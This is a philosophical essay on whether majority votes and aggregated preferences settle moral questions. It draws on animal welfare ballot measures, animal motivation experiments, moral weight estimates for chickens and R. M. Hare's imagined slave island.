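Some philosophers hold that one thing is morally better than another if a community of "ideal advisors" would prefer it. The advisors are people like us, but fully rational, well informed and impartial. Majority rule might seem more plausible on this kind of theory, since it is natural to suggest that the majority should decide when the advisors disagree.

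Adler argues that this suggestion runs into trouble. He starts from a few modest conditions:

- If every advisor prefers X to Y, then X is better. If every advisor finds X at least as good as Y, then it is.
- Every advisor has equal weight.
- Whether X is better than Y depends only on how the advisors rank X against Y.
- The resulting moral ranking must be consistent, so if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.

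Majority preferences can form a circle. Suppose three advisors are comparing cages, barns and free range for hens. One ranks barns first, then free range, then cages. Another ranks free range first, then cages, then barns, perhaps because hens in crowded barns peck each other. The third ranks cages first, then barns, then free range. Two of the three prefer barns to free range, two prefer free range to cages, and two prefer cages to barns. Whichever system is chosen, a majority prefers another, so majority preference can't determine which is best.

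If there are at least three options and the advisors might disagree in any way, only what Adler calls the Unanimity Rule meets his conditions. Under this rule, if one advisor prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X, neither option is better, and they are not equally good. Majority rule can also meet the conditions if the advisors can disagree only in limited ways. But Adler finds that it fails once we also require the same pattern of rankings to always give the same result, whatever the options are about, and add one more mild condition.

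The Unanimity Rule is hard to accept, since a single dissenter could prevent it from being true that cages are worse than barns. Michael Smith, a philosopher who defends this kind of theory, would reply that fully rational people would all agree. If he is right, nobody needs to count the advisors' votes, because they would all be the same. One could also reject some of Adler's conditions. He considers dropping the condition about comparing only two options at a time, which he acknowledges is controversial. Still, someone who wants majority rule to determine moral facts has to give up something fairly plausible.

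On this view, real elections are even further from settling moral facts. Nobody checked whether the 12 million people who voted on Proposition 12 were impartial or well informed, and any of them could vote based on the price of eggs.

### When votes, surveys and purchases disagree

In 2018, 61.6% of Sonoma County voters supported Proposition 12. Six years later, only 15.0% supported Measure J. The electorate had changed far too little to explain the difference. The petition for Measure J drew about 37,000 signatures, according to NorthBay biz's *Lessons from ‘J’ school*, slightly more than the 36,268 votes the measure received. Some signers presumably changed their minds, although people can also sign because they think an issue deserves a vote.

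The two measures placed different burdens on different people. Proposition 12 spread its costs over everyone in California who bought eggs or pork, and over farmers in many states. Measure J would have closed or shrunk farms that local people knew, including the county's largest suppliers to two well-known dairy companies, as KQED reported. One opponent told the broadcaster that the measure "has nothing to do with animal welfare" because local farmers already took great care of their animals. A voter who believed this could support better treatment for hens in 2018 and vote No in 2024 without changing their views.

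Surveys can show more support for a measure than it gets in an election. In a 2017 survey of about 1,100 American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals, 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In Denver, 36% voted for a ban, even though the city is more liberal than the country as a whole. But the two questions were not quite the same, because the Denver ban would have closed only one plant. *Denver Slaughterhouse Measure Reveals Impacts of Meat Industry* (Ionescu, 2024) cites Colorado State University research which found that most of the plant's sheep would have gone to slaughterhouses in other states. A person who opposed all slaughter could reasonably have thought that the ordinance would eliminate 160 jobs and save hardly any sheep.

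People's purchases often don't match their votes. Economists call it the "vote-buy gap" when people vote to ban products that they regularly buy. About 1.06 million Swiss citizens voted for the initiative, and any of them could already have bought food produced to a higher standard. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming averting price crisis flags industry* quotes a commentator, Darbellay, who hoped that after the vote people would "buy more consistently with their convictions". Darbellay also expected some No voters to buy more food with animal welfare labels. That is consistent with voting No, since someone may be happy to pay for better conditions but not want to force their neighbours to pay.

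### Whose preferences to believe

One explanation of the vote-buy gap is that purchases, unlike votes, don't reflect what people value, because a single shopper can achieve so little. Suppose a town has 1,000 shoppers, and each would pay up to $50 a year to get all the hens that supply the town out of cages. Cage-free eggs cost each shopper an extra $30 a year. A shopper who switches on her own frees a thousandth of the hens, which is worth five cents to her, so she buys the cheaper eggs. But with the same preferences, she will vote for a law that makes everyone switch, because she then pays $30 for something worth $50 to her. If most people are like her, a preference utilitarian should go by the vote, since the shopping figures would make it look as if nobody cared.

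Another explanation is that one ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter can express sympathy for hens without expecting to pay more for eggs as a result, while a shopper who chooses higher-welfare eggs pays the higher price herself. On this view, purchases are better evidence of how strong people's preferences are, and a preference utilitarian should give more weight to the majority who keep buying the cheaper eggs.

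The Sonoma results fit this explanation poorly. A vote for Measure J in 2024 was just as unlikely to decide the outcome as a vote for Proposition 12 in 2018, so voters could express sympathy for animals with just as little consequence, yet most of the support vanished. Perhaps voters were expressing sympathy for local farmers instead. If so, votes respond to who will bear the costs, even when each voter's share of the decision is tiny, and it is wrong to dismiss them as mere gestures.

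Purchases, too, are an imperfect measure of how strongly people care about hens. A rich shopper can pay an extra dollar for eggs more easily than a poor one who cares just as much about hens, so spending reflects income as well as concern. Shoppers also buy out of habit, and may not know how the hens that produced a particular carton were kept.

Votes and purchases are most likely both distorted, in different ways and to different degrees. If so, a preference utilitarian shouldn't simply trust either majority. She has to estimate what people would want if they knew how the animals lived, what the alternatives cost and what a law would change. This is a form of reflective correction, and it loses much of the appeal of citing a majority, because no one has counted the votes people would cast with that knowledge.

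### What a majority can decide

People who disagree about how hens should be treated still need a single rule about which eggs shops may sell. Giving everyone an equal vote is a fair way to choose one, and it gives the losing side a reason to obey the result even if they think it is mistaken. An opponent of slaughter in Denver has good reason to accept that the plant may legally stay open, but she doesn't have to accept that the slaughter there is right.

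Even this authority depends on who votes, a problem that also arose with slavery in 1860. Pig farmers in Iowa had no vote on Proposition 12, though it affects what they can sell in California, and foreign farmers had no vote on the Swiss import rules. Neither California's voters nor Congress represents the pigs, but supporters of the Save Our Bacon Act could fairly say that Congress represents the farmers as well as the shoppers. Supporters of Proposition 12 could fairly reply that Californians are entitled to decide what their own shops sell.

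A majority's view might also be evidence of what is right, even if it doesn't make anything right. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. If 101 people judge independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each has only a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Voters who all benefit from cheap eggs may well make the same mistake for the same reason, and adding more of them would then make the result less trustworthy. Adler adds that if people's moral preferences are only evidence of moral facts, some people may know more than others, and there is no longer a reason to give everyone equal weight.

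If a majority's vote made a practice right, caging a hen could be wrong in California and become acceptable once she was moved to another state. Campaigners who lost the vote in Sonoma County would also have nothing left to argue about. But they can accept that the farms are allowed to stay open and still try to persuade their neighbours that the majority voted the wrong way, which makes sense only if a majority can be mistaken.

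## Factory farming when the animals' preferences are counted

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, nearly eleven for every human, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles United Nations data for animal campaigners. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. A preference utilitarian who counts these animals has far more preferences to weigh than one who counts only voters.

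Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023) shows that most of the land animals slaughtered are chickens. The United Nations records fish by weight, so the number of fish has to be estimated. The estimate below for farmed fish comes from Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*, and the one for wild fish from a study described by Compassion in World Farming (2024), a campaign group whose research manager co-wrote the study. A large share of the wild fish is fed to farmed animals.

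| Animals | Killed or caught in a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Chickens | 73.8 billion | 2021 |
| Ducks | 4.3 billion | 2021 |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 2021 |
| Cattle | 332 million | 2021 |
| Farmed fish | 130 billion (86 to 180 billion) | 2022 |
| Wild fish | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | 2000–2019, per year |

"Factory farm" has no agreed definition. Estimates usually start from the US government's category of concentrated animal feeding operations, which requires at least 45 days of confinement a year. By that measure, about 99% of American farm animals lived on factory farms in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). Worldwide, the figure is about 74% of land animals, or 94% if farmed fish are included, but both worldwide estimates are very rough.

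The 74% refers to animals alive at any one time, about 23 billion of them. The factory-farmed share of animals killed in a year is probably higher, because chickens are especially likely to live on factory farms and farmers replace them every few weeks. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) puts the number of factory-farmed animals produced in 2020 at 76 billion.

A battery cage gives each laying hen about 430 to 450 square centimetres, roughly 70% of a sheet of A4 paper. Most of the world's laying hens lived in such cages in 2021, according to the research group Welfare Footprint. The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025) reports from government figures that 45.7% of hens in the United States lived outside such cages by June 2025. Many pregnant sows spend four months in a crate too narrow to turn around in, then nurse their piglets in another just as tight, according to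 Humane World for Animals' *Abolishing cages and crates*.

Chickens raised for meat mostly live loose in large sheds. At commercial densities they constantly bump into and disturb one another, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Farmed animals on land*. They also grow so fast that many struggle to stand after six weeks, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*.

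### What hens and pigs will work for

Researchers can estimate how much a hen wants a perch by testing how hard she will work to reach one. In *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, Olsson and Keeling (2002) trained hens to push through a weighted door and recorded the heaviest door each bird would open for food when hungry. Then, at nightfall, they put each of seven hens across the door from a perch. Over four days, they set the door at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of that bird's maximum.

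Six of the seven hens pushed through to the perch, and the median hen pushed 75% as hard for it as she had for food. When a solid board made the perch unusable, only one hen opened the door at any weight. The others evidently wanted to roost, not just to explore. Conventional battery cages have no perches.

Hens also work for nests. In *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, Cooper and Appleby (2003) trained twelve hens to open a locked door. Forty minutes before laying an egg, a hen worked about as hard to reach a nest as she did to return to her home pen and its food after four hours away. Twenty minutes before laying, she worked even harder to reach the nest.

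In *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access* (2025), Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues had nine hens push a door to reach feed and, in a later test, a grassy outdoor area. The door started at 150 grams and became 100 grams heavier every two days. The heaviest door a hen would open averaged 445 grams, more than a quarter of her body weight, with no significant difference between feed and grass. As the door got heavier, visits to the grass fell more slowly than visits to the feed.

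The researchers overstated their result when they concluded that hens wanted outdoor space more than feed. The hens received a ration every evening during the feed test, so they were never very hungry. They also took the feed test first, so they had two more weeks of practice by the time they pushed to reach the grass.

Results are mixed on how much chickens value litter, the loose material they scratch and bathe in. *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994) found that hens worked as readily for peat as for food. But in *Broiler Chicks’ Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling*, young meat chickens pushed hardest for feed, and earlier work by Marian Dawkins on adult hens had a similar result.

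Pigs will work to leave their stalls, though not as hard as they work for food. In *Movement or more food?*, Tokareva, Brown and Woodward (2021) tested twelve sows and twelve gilts, which are young females that have not had a litter. The pigs pressed a button for either three minutes in an alleyway or 200 grams of feed, and the number of presses required rose by half each day. On average, sows pressed up to 69 times for the alleyway and 369 times for feed. Gilts pressed up to 78 times for the alleyway and 212 times for feed, but the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant for them.

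The evidence that pigs want company is weaker than one might expect. In *Environmental requirements of pigs measured by behavioural demand functions*, Matthews and Ladewig (1994) found that pigs would work for contact with another pig, but as the work required increased, they kept working for food longer than for contact.

Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Motivation for group housing in gestating sows*, criticised that experiment because the contact was brief and limited. In their own test, sows living in stalls could work to earn a whole day in a pen with two familiar sows. For comparison, they could also work for the last sixteenth of their daily food after eating the rest for free. Only seven of the sixteen sows gave usable results. Three worked harder for the pen and four for the food, even though all seven must have been nearly full.

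Kirkden and Pajor tested dominant sows, which had less to fear from the others, so they concluded that sows have only a weak desire for a group pen of this kind. The pen had a bare slatted floor, and a better one might have attracted them more. Garner, Johnson and colleagues let 32 sows kept in stalls work for compost, straw, extra food or an empty trough. According to *The impact of environmentally enriched housing on sow motivation, behavior and welfare*, a Purdue University dissertation, sows worked hard for compost and straw but no harder for a rubber mat than for an empty trough, so people who want to help pigs can be wrong about what pigs want.

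The samples are small, but together the experiments leave little doubt that hens and pigs have preferences and that some are stronger than others. However, these tests, like Harsanyi's lottery tickets, can't be used to compare the strength of preferences between individuals. A hen may want a perch three-quarters as much as she wants food when hungry, but the door test doesn't measure how strong either desire is compared with a person's wish to eat chicken.

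### One person's chicken for a year

Suppose Dan eats 25 chickens a year. The philosopher Alastair Norcross used this number as an illustration in a passage quoted in *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty* (Davies 2016). The world average was about nine in 2021. If each bird lives for six weeks, Dan's diet requires 25 × 6 = 150 weeks of chicken life a year, so on an average day about three birds are alive in a shed to supply him.

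To compare the harm to the birds with Dan's loss, we need a unit that applies to both. One unit is the harm to a person of a week in conditions that would frustrate their wants as much as the shed frustrates a chicken's, with constant crowding, sore legs and no way out. A week in the shed is then w units for a chicken, where w is the weight per bird. The harm per bird is 6w, and the harm from Dan's diet is 150w. These figures leave out the killing, which needs separate treatment.

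If Dan gives up chicken, he loses some pleasure and convenience, but he can eat something else. We can measure this loss by the longest time he would spend in the human version of the shed in order to keep eating chicken for a year. Suppose he would accept one week, which seems generous. The harm is greater than his loss if 150w is greater than 1, so the verdict flips at w = 1/150, or about 0.0067. In general, the break-even weight is

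w = (weeks the consumer would accept) / (birds eaten × weeks each bird lives).

| Longest time the consumer would accept | 25 birds a year | 9 birds a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.0010 | 0.0026 |
| One week | 0.0067 | 0.019 |
| Four weeks | 0.027 | 0.074 |

If a chicken's real moral weight is higher than the number in the table, a preference utilitarian should conclude that the diet does more harm than good.

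The calculation assumes that the birds' lives contain more frustration than satisfaction. Chickens in sheds get food and warmth. If those mattered more to them than the crowding and lameness, giving up chicken would prevent lives that were good on balance, and counting the birds' preferences more heavily would strengthen the case for eating chicken. It is hard to believe that food and warmth matter more to a bird that struggles to stand, but push-door experiments can't test this because they don't offer the choice of never having lived.

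### How much a chicken counts

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of different species' "welfare range", the gap between the best and worst states an animal can be in, with the human range set at 1. The researchers looked for evidence of dozens of relevant traits in each species, combined several models of how these traits relate to welfare, and adjusted for the chance that the species is not conscious. Their median estimates were 0.332 for chickens and 0.515 for pigs. The chicken estimate is about 50 times Dan's break-even weight and more than four times the highest number in the table.

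These estimates are extremely uncertain. For chickens, the 90% range ran from 0.002 to 0.869, a more than 400-fold difference. At the low end, Dan's diet would do more good than harm. The project also assumed hedonism, so its estimates may not match how strongly animals can want things.

Setting weights in proportion to neuron counts can also reverse the verdict. A chicken has roughly 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a chicken's weight would be about 0.0026, less than half of Dan's break-even weight. Rethink Priorities argued against relying on neuron counts alone, because nobody has shown that having more neurons makes experiences proportionally more intense.

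But uncertainty helps Dan less than it may seem to. A utilitarian who is unsure of a weight should average over the possibilities. Suppose Dan thinks there is a 90% chance that chickens count for nothing and a 10% chance that their weight is 0.332. The average is 0.033, which is still five times his break-even weight. If these are the only two possibilities, he has to be about 98% sure that chickens count for nothing for his diet to be justified.

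Dan could argue instead that his shopping makes no difference to any chicken. Norcross replies that it might. Suppose that farmers breed 250,000 fewer birds a year whenever another 10,000 people give up chicken. If Dan gives it up, he has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering that reduction, so on average he saves 25 birds a year. Budolfson (2015) answers in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?* that waste and slack at each stage of the supply chain absorb nearly all such effects before they reach a farm. For example, ranchers who lease public land tend to graze as many cattle as their permits allow, even if the price of beef changes slightly. He thinks one shopper's expected effect is close to zero, and far below the average effect per shopper.

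With a weight of 0.332, Budolfson's objection succeeds only if Dan's expected effect is below half a bird a year, a fiftieth of the average. If 10,000 people who stop buying chicken together reduce production, some of their decisions must have a large effect, and Dan would need a reason to think that his is not one of them. The objection also doesn't apply to whether chicken farming as a whole is wrong. If ten million people eat as Dan does, the harm and the loss are both ten million times as large, so the break-even weight stays the same.

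### Who draws the moral circle?

The best-known argument for including animals in the moral circle is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equally strong interests equal weight, whoever has them. The principle allows different treatment where interests differ, so hens need not be given a vote. It also allows a chicken's preferences to be given less weight if they are less intense, but not simply because the chicken is not human.

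Equal consideration doesn't help much when we don't know whether a being has any interests. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that if a being has a non-negligible chance of mattering morally, we should give it at least some consideration when we decide how to act. He applies this to insects and some future AI systems. His argument is much like the one that a 10% chance that chickens matter is enough to count against Dan's diet.

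One objection is that people still decide whose preferences count. If a majority of people decides, hens are in the same position as the enslaved majority in South Carolina, because those who benefit from excluding them decide whether to exclude them. Factory farms hold nearly three land animals for each human, so humans would be the minority if all of those animals could vote too.

Political theorists face a similar problem with human voters. A community can't use a vote to settle who may vote, because it would first have to know who may take part. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He concluded that the principle points toward giving virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, since almost any decision might affect almost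 anyone.

A vote on cages affects hens, so they could have trustees who hold a share of the votes and must cast them as the hens would want. That would be better than no representation. But people would still appoint the trustees and decide how many votes they got. Any real institution for representing animals will have this weakness.

The objection is less damaging to preference utilitarianism as a moral theory. On that theory, a hen counts because she has preferences, whether or not most people admit that she has them. A trustee who claimed that hens don't care about perches would be mistaken, and experiments could show this.

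However, the rule that every being with preferences counts can't come from adding up preferences, because nobody can start adding without knowing whose preferences to include. Preference utilitarians have to defend that rule as a separate moral principle. If most people preferred to exclude hens, that preference would be counted in the total, but it could not determine whose preferences the total includes.

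### Trillions of small animals

If animals' preferences are counted, small animals may be so numerous that they outweigh human beings. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025), a Rethink Priorities report, predicts that farmers could slaughter almost 6 trillion animals in 2033, about 95% of them invertebrates such as shrimps and insects. If these invertebrates live for six weeks on average, about 660 billion of them will be alive at any time. If a human counts as 1, Rethink Priorities' median estimates were 0.031 for a shrimp and 0.013 for a black soldier fly, whose larvae farmers raise for animal feed. Even if each invertebrate counted for only 0.013, together they would count for about as much as the whole human population.

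Wild animals are far more numerous, and many of them eat one another. Davies mentions the philosopher Jeff McMahan's suggestion that reducing animal suffering might eventually mean replacing carnivorous species with plant-eating ones. McMahan thinks trying this with our present knowledge would be extremely unwise.

A preference utilitarian who rejects Dan's diet because chickens might matter can't dismiss insects on the grounds that they may feel and want nothing. That is possible, and the low end of Rethink Priorities' range for insects is zero, but she has to average over the possibilities for insects as she does for chickens.

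A better reply is that preference utilitarians compare what humans and insects would each gain or lose from a particular choice, rather than the overall importance of the two groups. If farmers fed their animals soy instead of insect larvae, people would lose very little. So even if the preferences of farmed insects counted for a huge amount in total, people wouldn't necessarily have to make great sacrifices.

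Some conflicts would be more serious, such as when farmers use pesticides to protect crops that people need. If the insects' preferences outweigh people's there, a preference utilitarian has to put the insects first, unless she limits how far very small claims can add up. That limit is also relevant to the utility monster. Sebo accepts that people may give themselves some priority for now, partly because they can't help others without looking after themselves. But he rejects the assumption that human interests must always come first, and anyone who adds up preferences without a limit has to reject it too.

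### Painless killing and replacement

The calculation for Dan leaves out the birds' deaths because it is unclear how much a preference utilitarian can object to them. Killing an animal painlessly frustrates its preferences only if it has preferences about its future.

The replaceability argument builds on this. Suppose a farmer gives chickens good lives, kills them painlessly at six weeks and replaces each one with another that is just as content, so the total never falls. Counted this way, 43 chickens that live for six weeks each, one after another, are as good as one chicken that lives for five years.

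In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) replied with what he called the debit view of preferences. On this view, a preference is like a debt that is cancelled when the preference is satisfied, so creating a new animal and giving it what it wants produces no net gain. Killing an animal that wanted to go on living leaves that preference unsatisfied, and satisfying the new animal's preferences does not make up for it.

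The debit view blocks the replaceability argument for animals that have preferences about their future, but it has a serious drawback. On a strict version of the view, it would have been better if someone who gets 999 of the 1,000 things she wants in life had never existed, because one of her preferences is left unsatisfied. Singer acknowledged that the view has problems, and said he had become more open to the idea that some things are good regardless of anyone's present preferences. Accepting that idea means giving up the claim that only preferences matter.

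The debit view also gives little protection to an animal that lives mainly in the present. Singer wrote that such an animal can want to escape a pain it feels now but cannot want a future without pain. He thought the ability to look ahead was a matter of degree, and pointed to studies in which scrub jays seemed to plan. The nest experiments show hens working for something they will need within the hour, but provide no evidence that chickens have any wishes about next month.

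A preference utilitarian can fairly say that the replaceability argument does not justify present farming, because it applies only to animals that live well and die without pain, and most farm animals don't live well. In the calculation for Dan, his diet was wrong even without counting the deaths. Davies adds that even if an animal is better off living and being killed than never existing, it doesn't follow that the living animal would rationally consent to being killed.

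A consistent preference utilitarian may still have to accept a farm that gives chickens good lives and kills them painlessly, because chickens don't have plans for the future. Newborn babies don't either, so the same reasoning applies to them. The utilitarian can reply that parents want their babies to live, but then a baby is protected only if somebody wants it. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to kill an unwanted baby or a contented hen needs a reason that doesn't depend on present preferences, such as the value of the life it would have had.

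### Taking pleasure in being above animals

Calculations like Dan's count what people gain from eating animals, but people may also gain from having power over animals. Davies adapts an argument by Nathaniel Coleman, who thinks that utilitarian arguments against American slavery underestimate its benefits to white people. Some slaveholders enjoyed their slaves' misery and felt secure because they controlled so much labour, and even white people who owned no slaves gained a higher social status.

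Davies finds similar benefits in the use of animals. The meat industry provides jobs and financial security, and some of the people in charge of animals presumably enjoy mistreating them. Everyone else benefits from belonging to a group that nobody may treat like cattle, and people show that they value this when they complain about being packed into a train "like cattle". A theory that counts all preferences has to include the preferences for these benefits. Davies was writing about pleasure, but his argument applies at least as well to preferences, since a person can want to rank above animals without getting much pleasure from it.

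Factory farms hold 23 billion land animals at any time, which comes to about 146 weeks of animal life a year for each human being. If the conditions are as bad as in Dan's example and each animal has the median weight for a chicken, the harm per person is equivalent to spending about 48 weeks of each year in the human version of the shed. To offset this harm, every person on earth would have to gain that much from animal farming. Even at Dan's break-even weight of 0.0067, the gain would have to be worth as much to everyone as avoiding about one week a year in the shed, including people who hardly ever eat meat. Davies himself agrees that utilitarians should condemn many current practices in industrial farming.

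Davies's argument is stronger for entertainment than for food, because feeding more people harms more animals, while a single bullfight can entertain any number of television viewers. Suppose the bull loses 100 units, and each viewer gains only a thousandth of a unit more from the fight than from watching football. The viewers' total gain equals the bull's loss with 100,000 viewers and is 100 times as large with ten million. People who hate bullfighting also lose something when it is on television, but he doubts this would change the result, because many of them would not watch.

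The philosopher R. G. Frey raised a similar objection, that most people don't weigh a rapist's desire against the victim's at all. Singer accepts that, "horrible as it may sound", all desires count at the most basic level, including a sadist's desire to torture. But he argues that victims lose far more than sadists gain, so societies are right to ban torture, discourage the desire for it and then give that desire no weight in everyday decisions.

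With one bull and ten million viewers, Singer can't assume that the bull loses more than the viewers gain. He could still argue that society would do better in the long run if people stopped wanting to watch bullfights, since they would then lose nothing without them. That is plausible if viewers can learn to enjoy football just as much, but it makes the bull's protection depend on how easily people's tastes change.

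Harsanyi's filter would remove the preferences of viewers who enjoy the bull's pain. But many viewers may care only about the matador's skill, just as a planter might care only about his profits, and the filter would leave their preferences in the total. Anyone who believes that no audience could be large enough to justify the fight needs a rights constraint to protect the bull.

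## Hare's imaginary island: slavery that satisfies more preferences than freedom

The bull loses so that the viewers can gain, but in a case invented by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, the apparent victims gain too. Hare's article "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979) answers the familiar complaint that a utilitarian would have to condone slavery, or even recommend it, if it maximized utility. Japanese forces had captured Hare himself at Singapore in 1942 and forced him to work on the railway from Siam to Burma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*.

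### Juba and Camaica

Hare imagines a Caribbean in which the Napoleonic Wars ended differently. The European powers leave two neighbouring islands, Juba and Camaica, to govern themselves. In Juba, the leader of a slave militia takes power. He keeps slavery but bans cruel punishments, pays the slaves a wage and has the plantations run for everyone's good. The workers are still slaves, because the government can tell them where to live and what work to do.

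In Camaica the slaves free themselves and seize what land they can. Their government is weak, the economy fails and many people starve. Camaicans set out in boats to become slaves in Juba, in such numbers that Juba needs coastguards, who are slaves themselves, to turn them back.

According to Clark's *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), Hare understood a slave as someone whose rights, if she has any, depend entirely on laws she had no part in making, and who cannot appeal against her owner. A slave in this sense can still live comfortably.

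A vote that included the slaves would probably have ended slavery in South Carolina, but it might well keep slavery in Juba if the only alternative was to live like the Camaicans. The result in Juba doesn't depend on anyone's malice or contempt, so widening the moral circle or filtering out antisocial preferences would not change it.

Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. This did not commit him to introducing it in Camaica, where somebody would first have to force free people into it. But he thought that real masters would hardly ever treat slaves as Juba's rulers do, and that owning people would gradually corrupt the masters until any advantages disappeared. The online forum thread *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013) quotes Hare's view that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts". A utilitarian can't know that slavery would be wrong in all circumstances,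 and has to show from history that it produces misery.

Even in Juba, the verdict depends on what would replace slavery. Suppose a slave's life there is worth 60 units of preference satisfaction, after subtracting whatever she loses by being unfree, and a Camaican's life is worth 30. If abolition turned Juba into another Camaica, it would cost each slave 30 units. But suppose there is a probability p that a free Juba would stay well governed, with lives worth 70. Abolition is then worth

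70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p,

which is more than 60 if p is above 75%.

Clark notes that Hare's Camaica is poor because its government is inefficient. A reformer in Juba could therefore ask for both free workers and a competent government. A participant in natcphd's thread pointed out that employers can hire free people to do any work that is worth its cost, and that any work that stops after abolition wasn't worth doing. Hare's verdict holds only if he builds into the story something that prevents Juba from making this change.

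### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture given the year before the article appeared, Hare (1978) explained why a utilitarian should usually rely on firm principles rather than calculation. He did not want people to weigh the harms and benefits of slavery whenever somebody proposed it.

At what Hare called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as telling the truth. Breaking one feels wrong even to someone who is sure that it is the right thing to do. Hare imagined smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be certain that he ought to lie but would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore refused to call such principles rules of thumb, which an engineer can ignore without a qualm.

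At the critical level, a person looks at a situation in full detail and asks what would be best for everyone in it. An "archangel", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, would need only this kind of thinking. The "prole", a name Hare took from George Orwell, is the opposite extreme, someone who can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is a mixture of the two, and how far people should trust their own calculations depends on the mixture. People under pressure easily "cook" the results, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie will do a great deal of good. A master estimating how much his slaves mind being slaves has a strong motive to underestimate it.

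Hare thought that the critical level leads to preference utilitarianism by logic alone. LeBon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, reconstructs the full argument from Hare's 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. Its main steps are these:

1. If I say that someone ought to do something, I am prescribing it for every situation of exactly the same kind, including those in which I am in another person's position.
2. To judge rationally, I have to know what everyone affected wants and how strongly.
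3. I can't fully know this unless I now want, just as strongly, to get what they want if I were in their position with their preferences.
4. Since my judgement has to cover every position at once, I must combine these wants as if they were all mine. I can then prescribe only the act that satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength.

The move from the third step to the fourth is open to doubt. A slaveholder could know how badly a slave wants to leave, and want to be set free himself if he were ever in her place, without wanting to free her now. Hare would reply that the slaveholder then can't sincerely say that he ought to keep her. But as LeBon explains, Hare allowed that a person may decline to make any moral judgements, and tried to show only that this would be imprudent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry praises Hare's theory but says that posterity is unlikely to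 accept its logic as valid.

We also use the critical level to choose principles for the intuitive level. Hare compared this with deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to wear one every time, even though a driver can imagine a fire in which the belt would kill him. The choice depends on how good or bad the results are and how often they occur.

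We can apply the same method to a principle against slavery. Suppose that a slave system like Juba's leaves each slave 30 units better off than the alternative, and an ordinary one leaves each slave 300 units worse off. People who permit slavery whenever it looks benign will do more good than harm only if more than ten in eleven of the systems they permit turn out like Juba's. Because the people judging would often be hoping to own the slaves, a rule with no exceptions would almost certainly do better. This is a strong argument for bringing children up to condemn slavery outright, even if one or two real cases would have been exceptions.

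### Slavery under real masters

The history of the British Caribbean supports Hare's low opinion of masters. Owners there drove slaves to death, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Three Philosophers on Slavery*, a course handout that draws on work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. The handout also reports that seven years after Britain passed an emancipation act in 1833, free workers were producing a much smaller surplus than slaves had. Many plantations went bankrupt, freed people's wages fell, and there were calls to bring back slave labour.

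This counts against Bentham's prediction that free workers would produce more. Hare's condemnation still holds, because a smaller harvest doesn't necessarily mean less preference satisfaction overall. If people who can choose their hours produce less sugar, the extra sugar was probably not worth the labour to them. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument at the time. He asked how many luxuries were worth the work of producing them, and thought people needed more leisure.

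Mill also doubted that slaveholders wanted slaves mainly for what they produced. In an 1862 review quoted by natcphd, he wrote that supporters valued slavery for making slaveholders "the sole depositaries of social prestige and political power". People with that motive would have little interest in a reform like Juba's, which gives slaves wages and legal protection. Checking whether they had carried out the reform would also be hard, since the slaves best placed to report abuse would depend on the people they accused.

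### Is it wrong to own someone who lives well?

Many people would say that slavery is wrong because one person owns another, and that misery only makes it worse. *Why was Slavery Wrong?*, an essay on David Ellerman's website, is about whether slavery was wrong because slaves didn't consent or because it treated persons as things. Most people now say it was the lack of consent. But since antiquity, some defenders of slavery have argued that slaves did consent, or had made a kind of contract.

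The Camaicans in the boats consent, though hunger leaves them little choice. If slavery were wrong only because slaves are unwilling, there would be little objection to letting them in, but there would still be an objection to keeping people who were born in Juba and want to leave.

Juba's laws treat people as things much less than American laws did. Its rulers can't beat the workers or withhold their wages. They can still direct where people live and work, but ordinary governments use the same power when they conscript soldiers. So an opponent of Juba has to explain why its workers are wronged and conscripts are not, or object to both.

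Clark draws on anarchist writers who would object to both. He quotes J. R. R. Tolkien's remark that "the most improper job of any man, even saints, is bossing other men". He also cites *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the philosopher Robert Nozick tells the story of a slave whose situation improves step by step. The master stops beating him at whim, then lets him work in the city in return for a share of his wages. Later, the master hands over his powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on what everyone must do. Finally, they let the original slave vote too, but his vote matters only if theirs are tied. Nozick asks at which step the man stopped being a slave.

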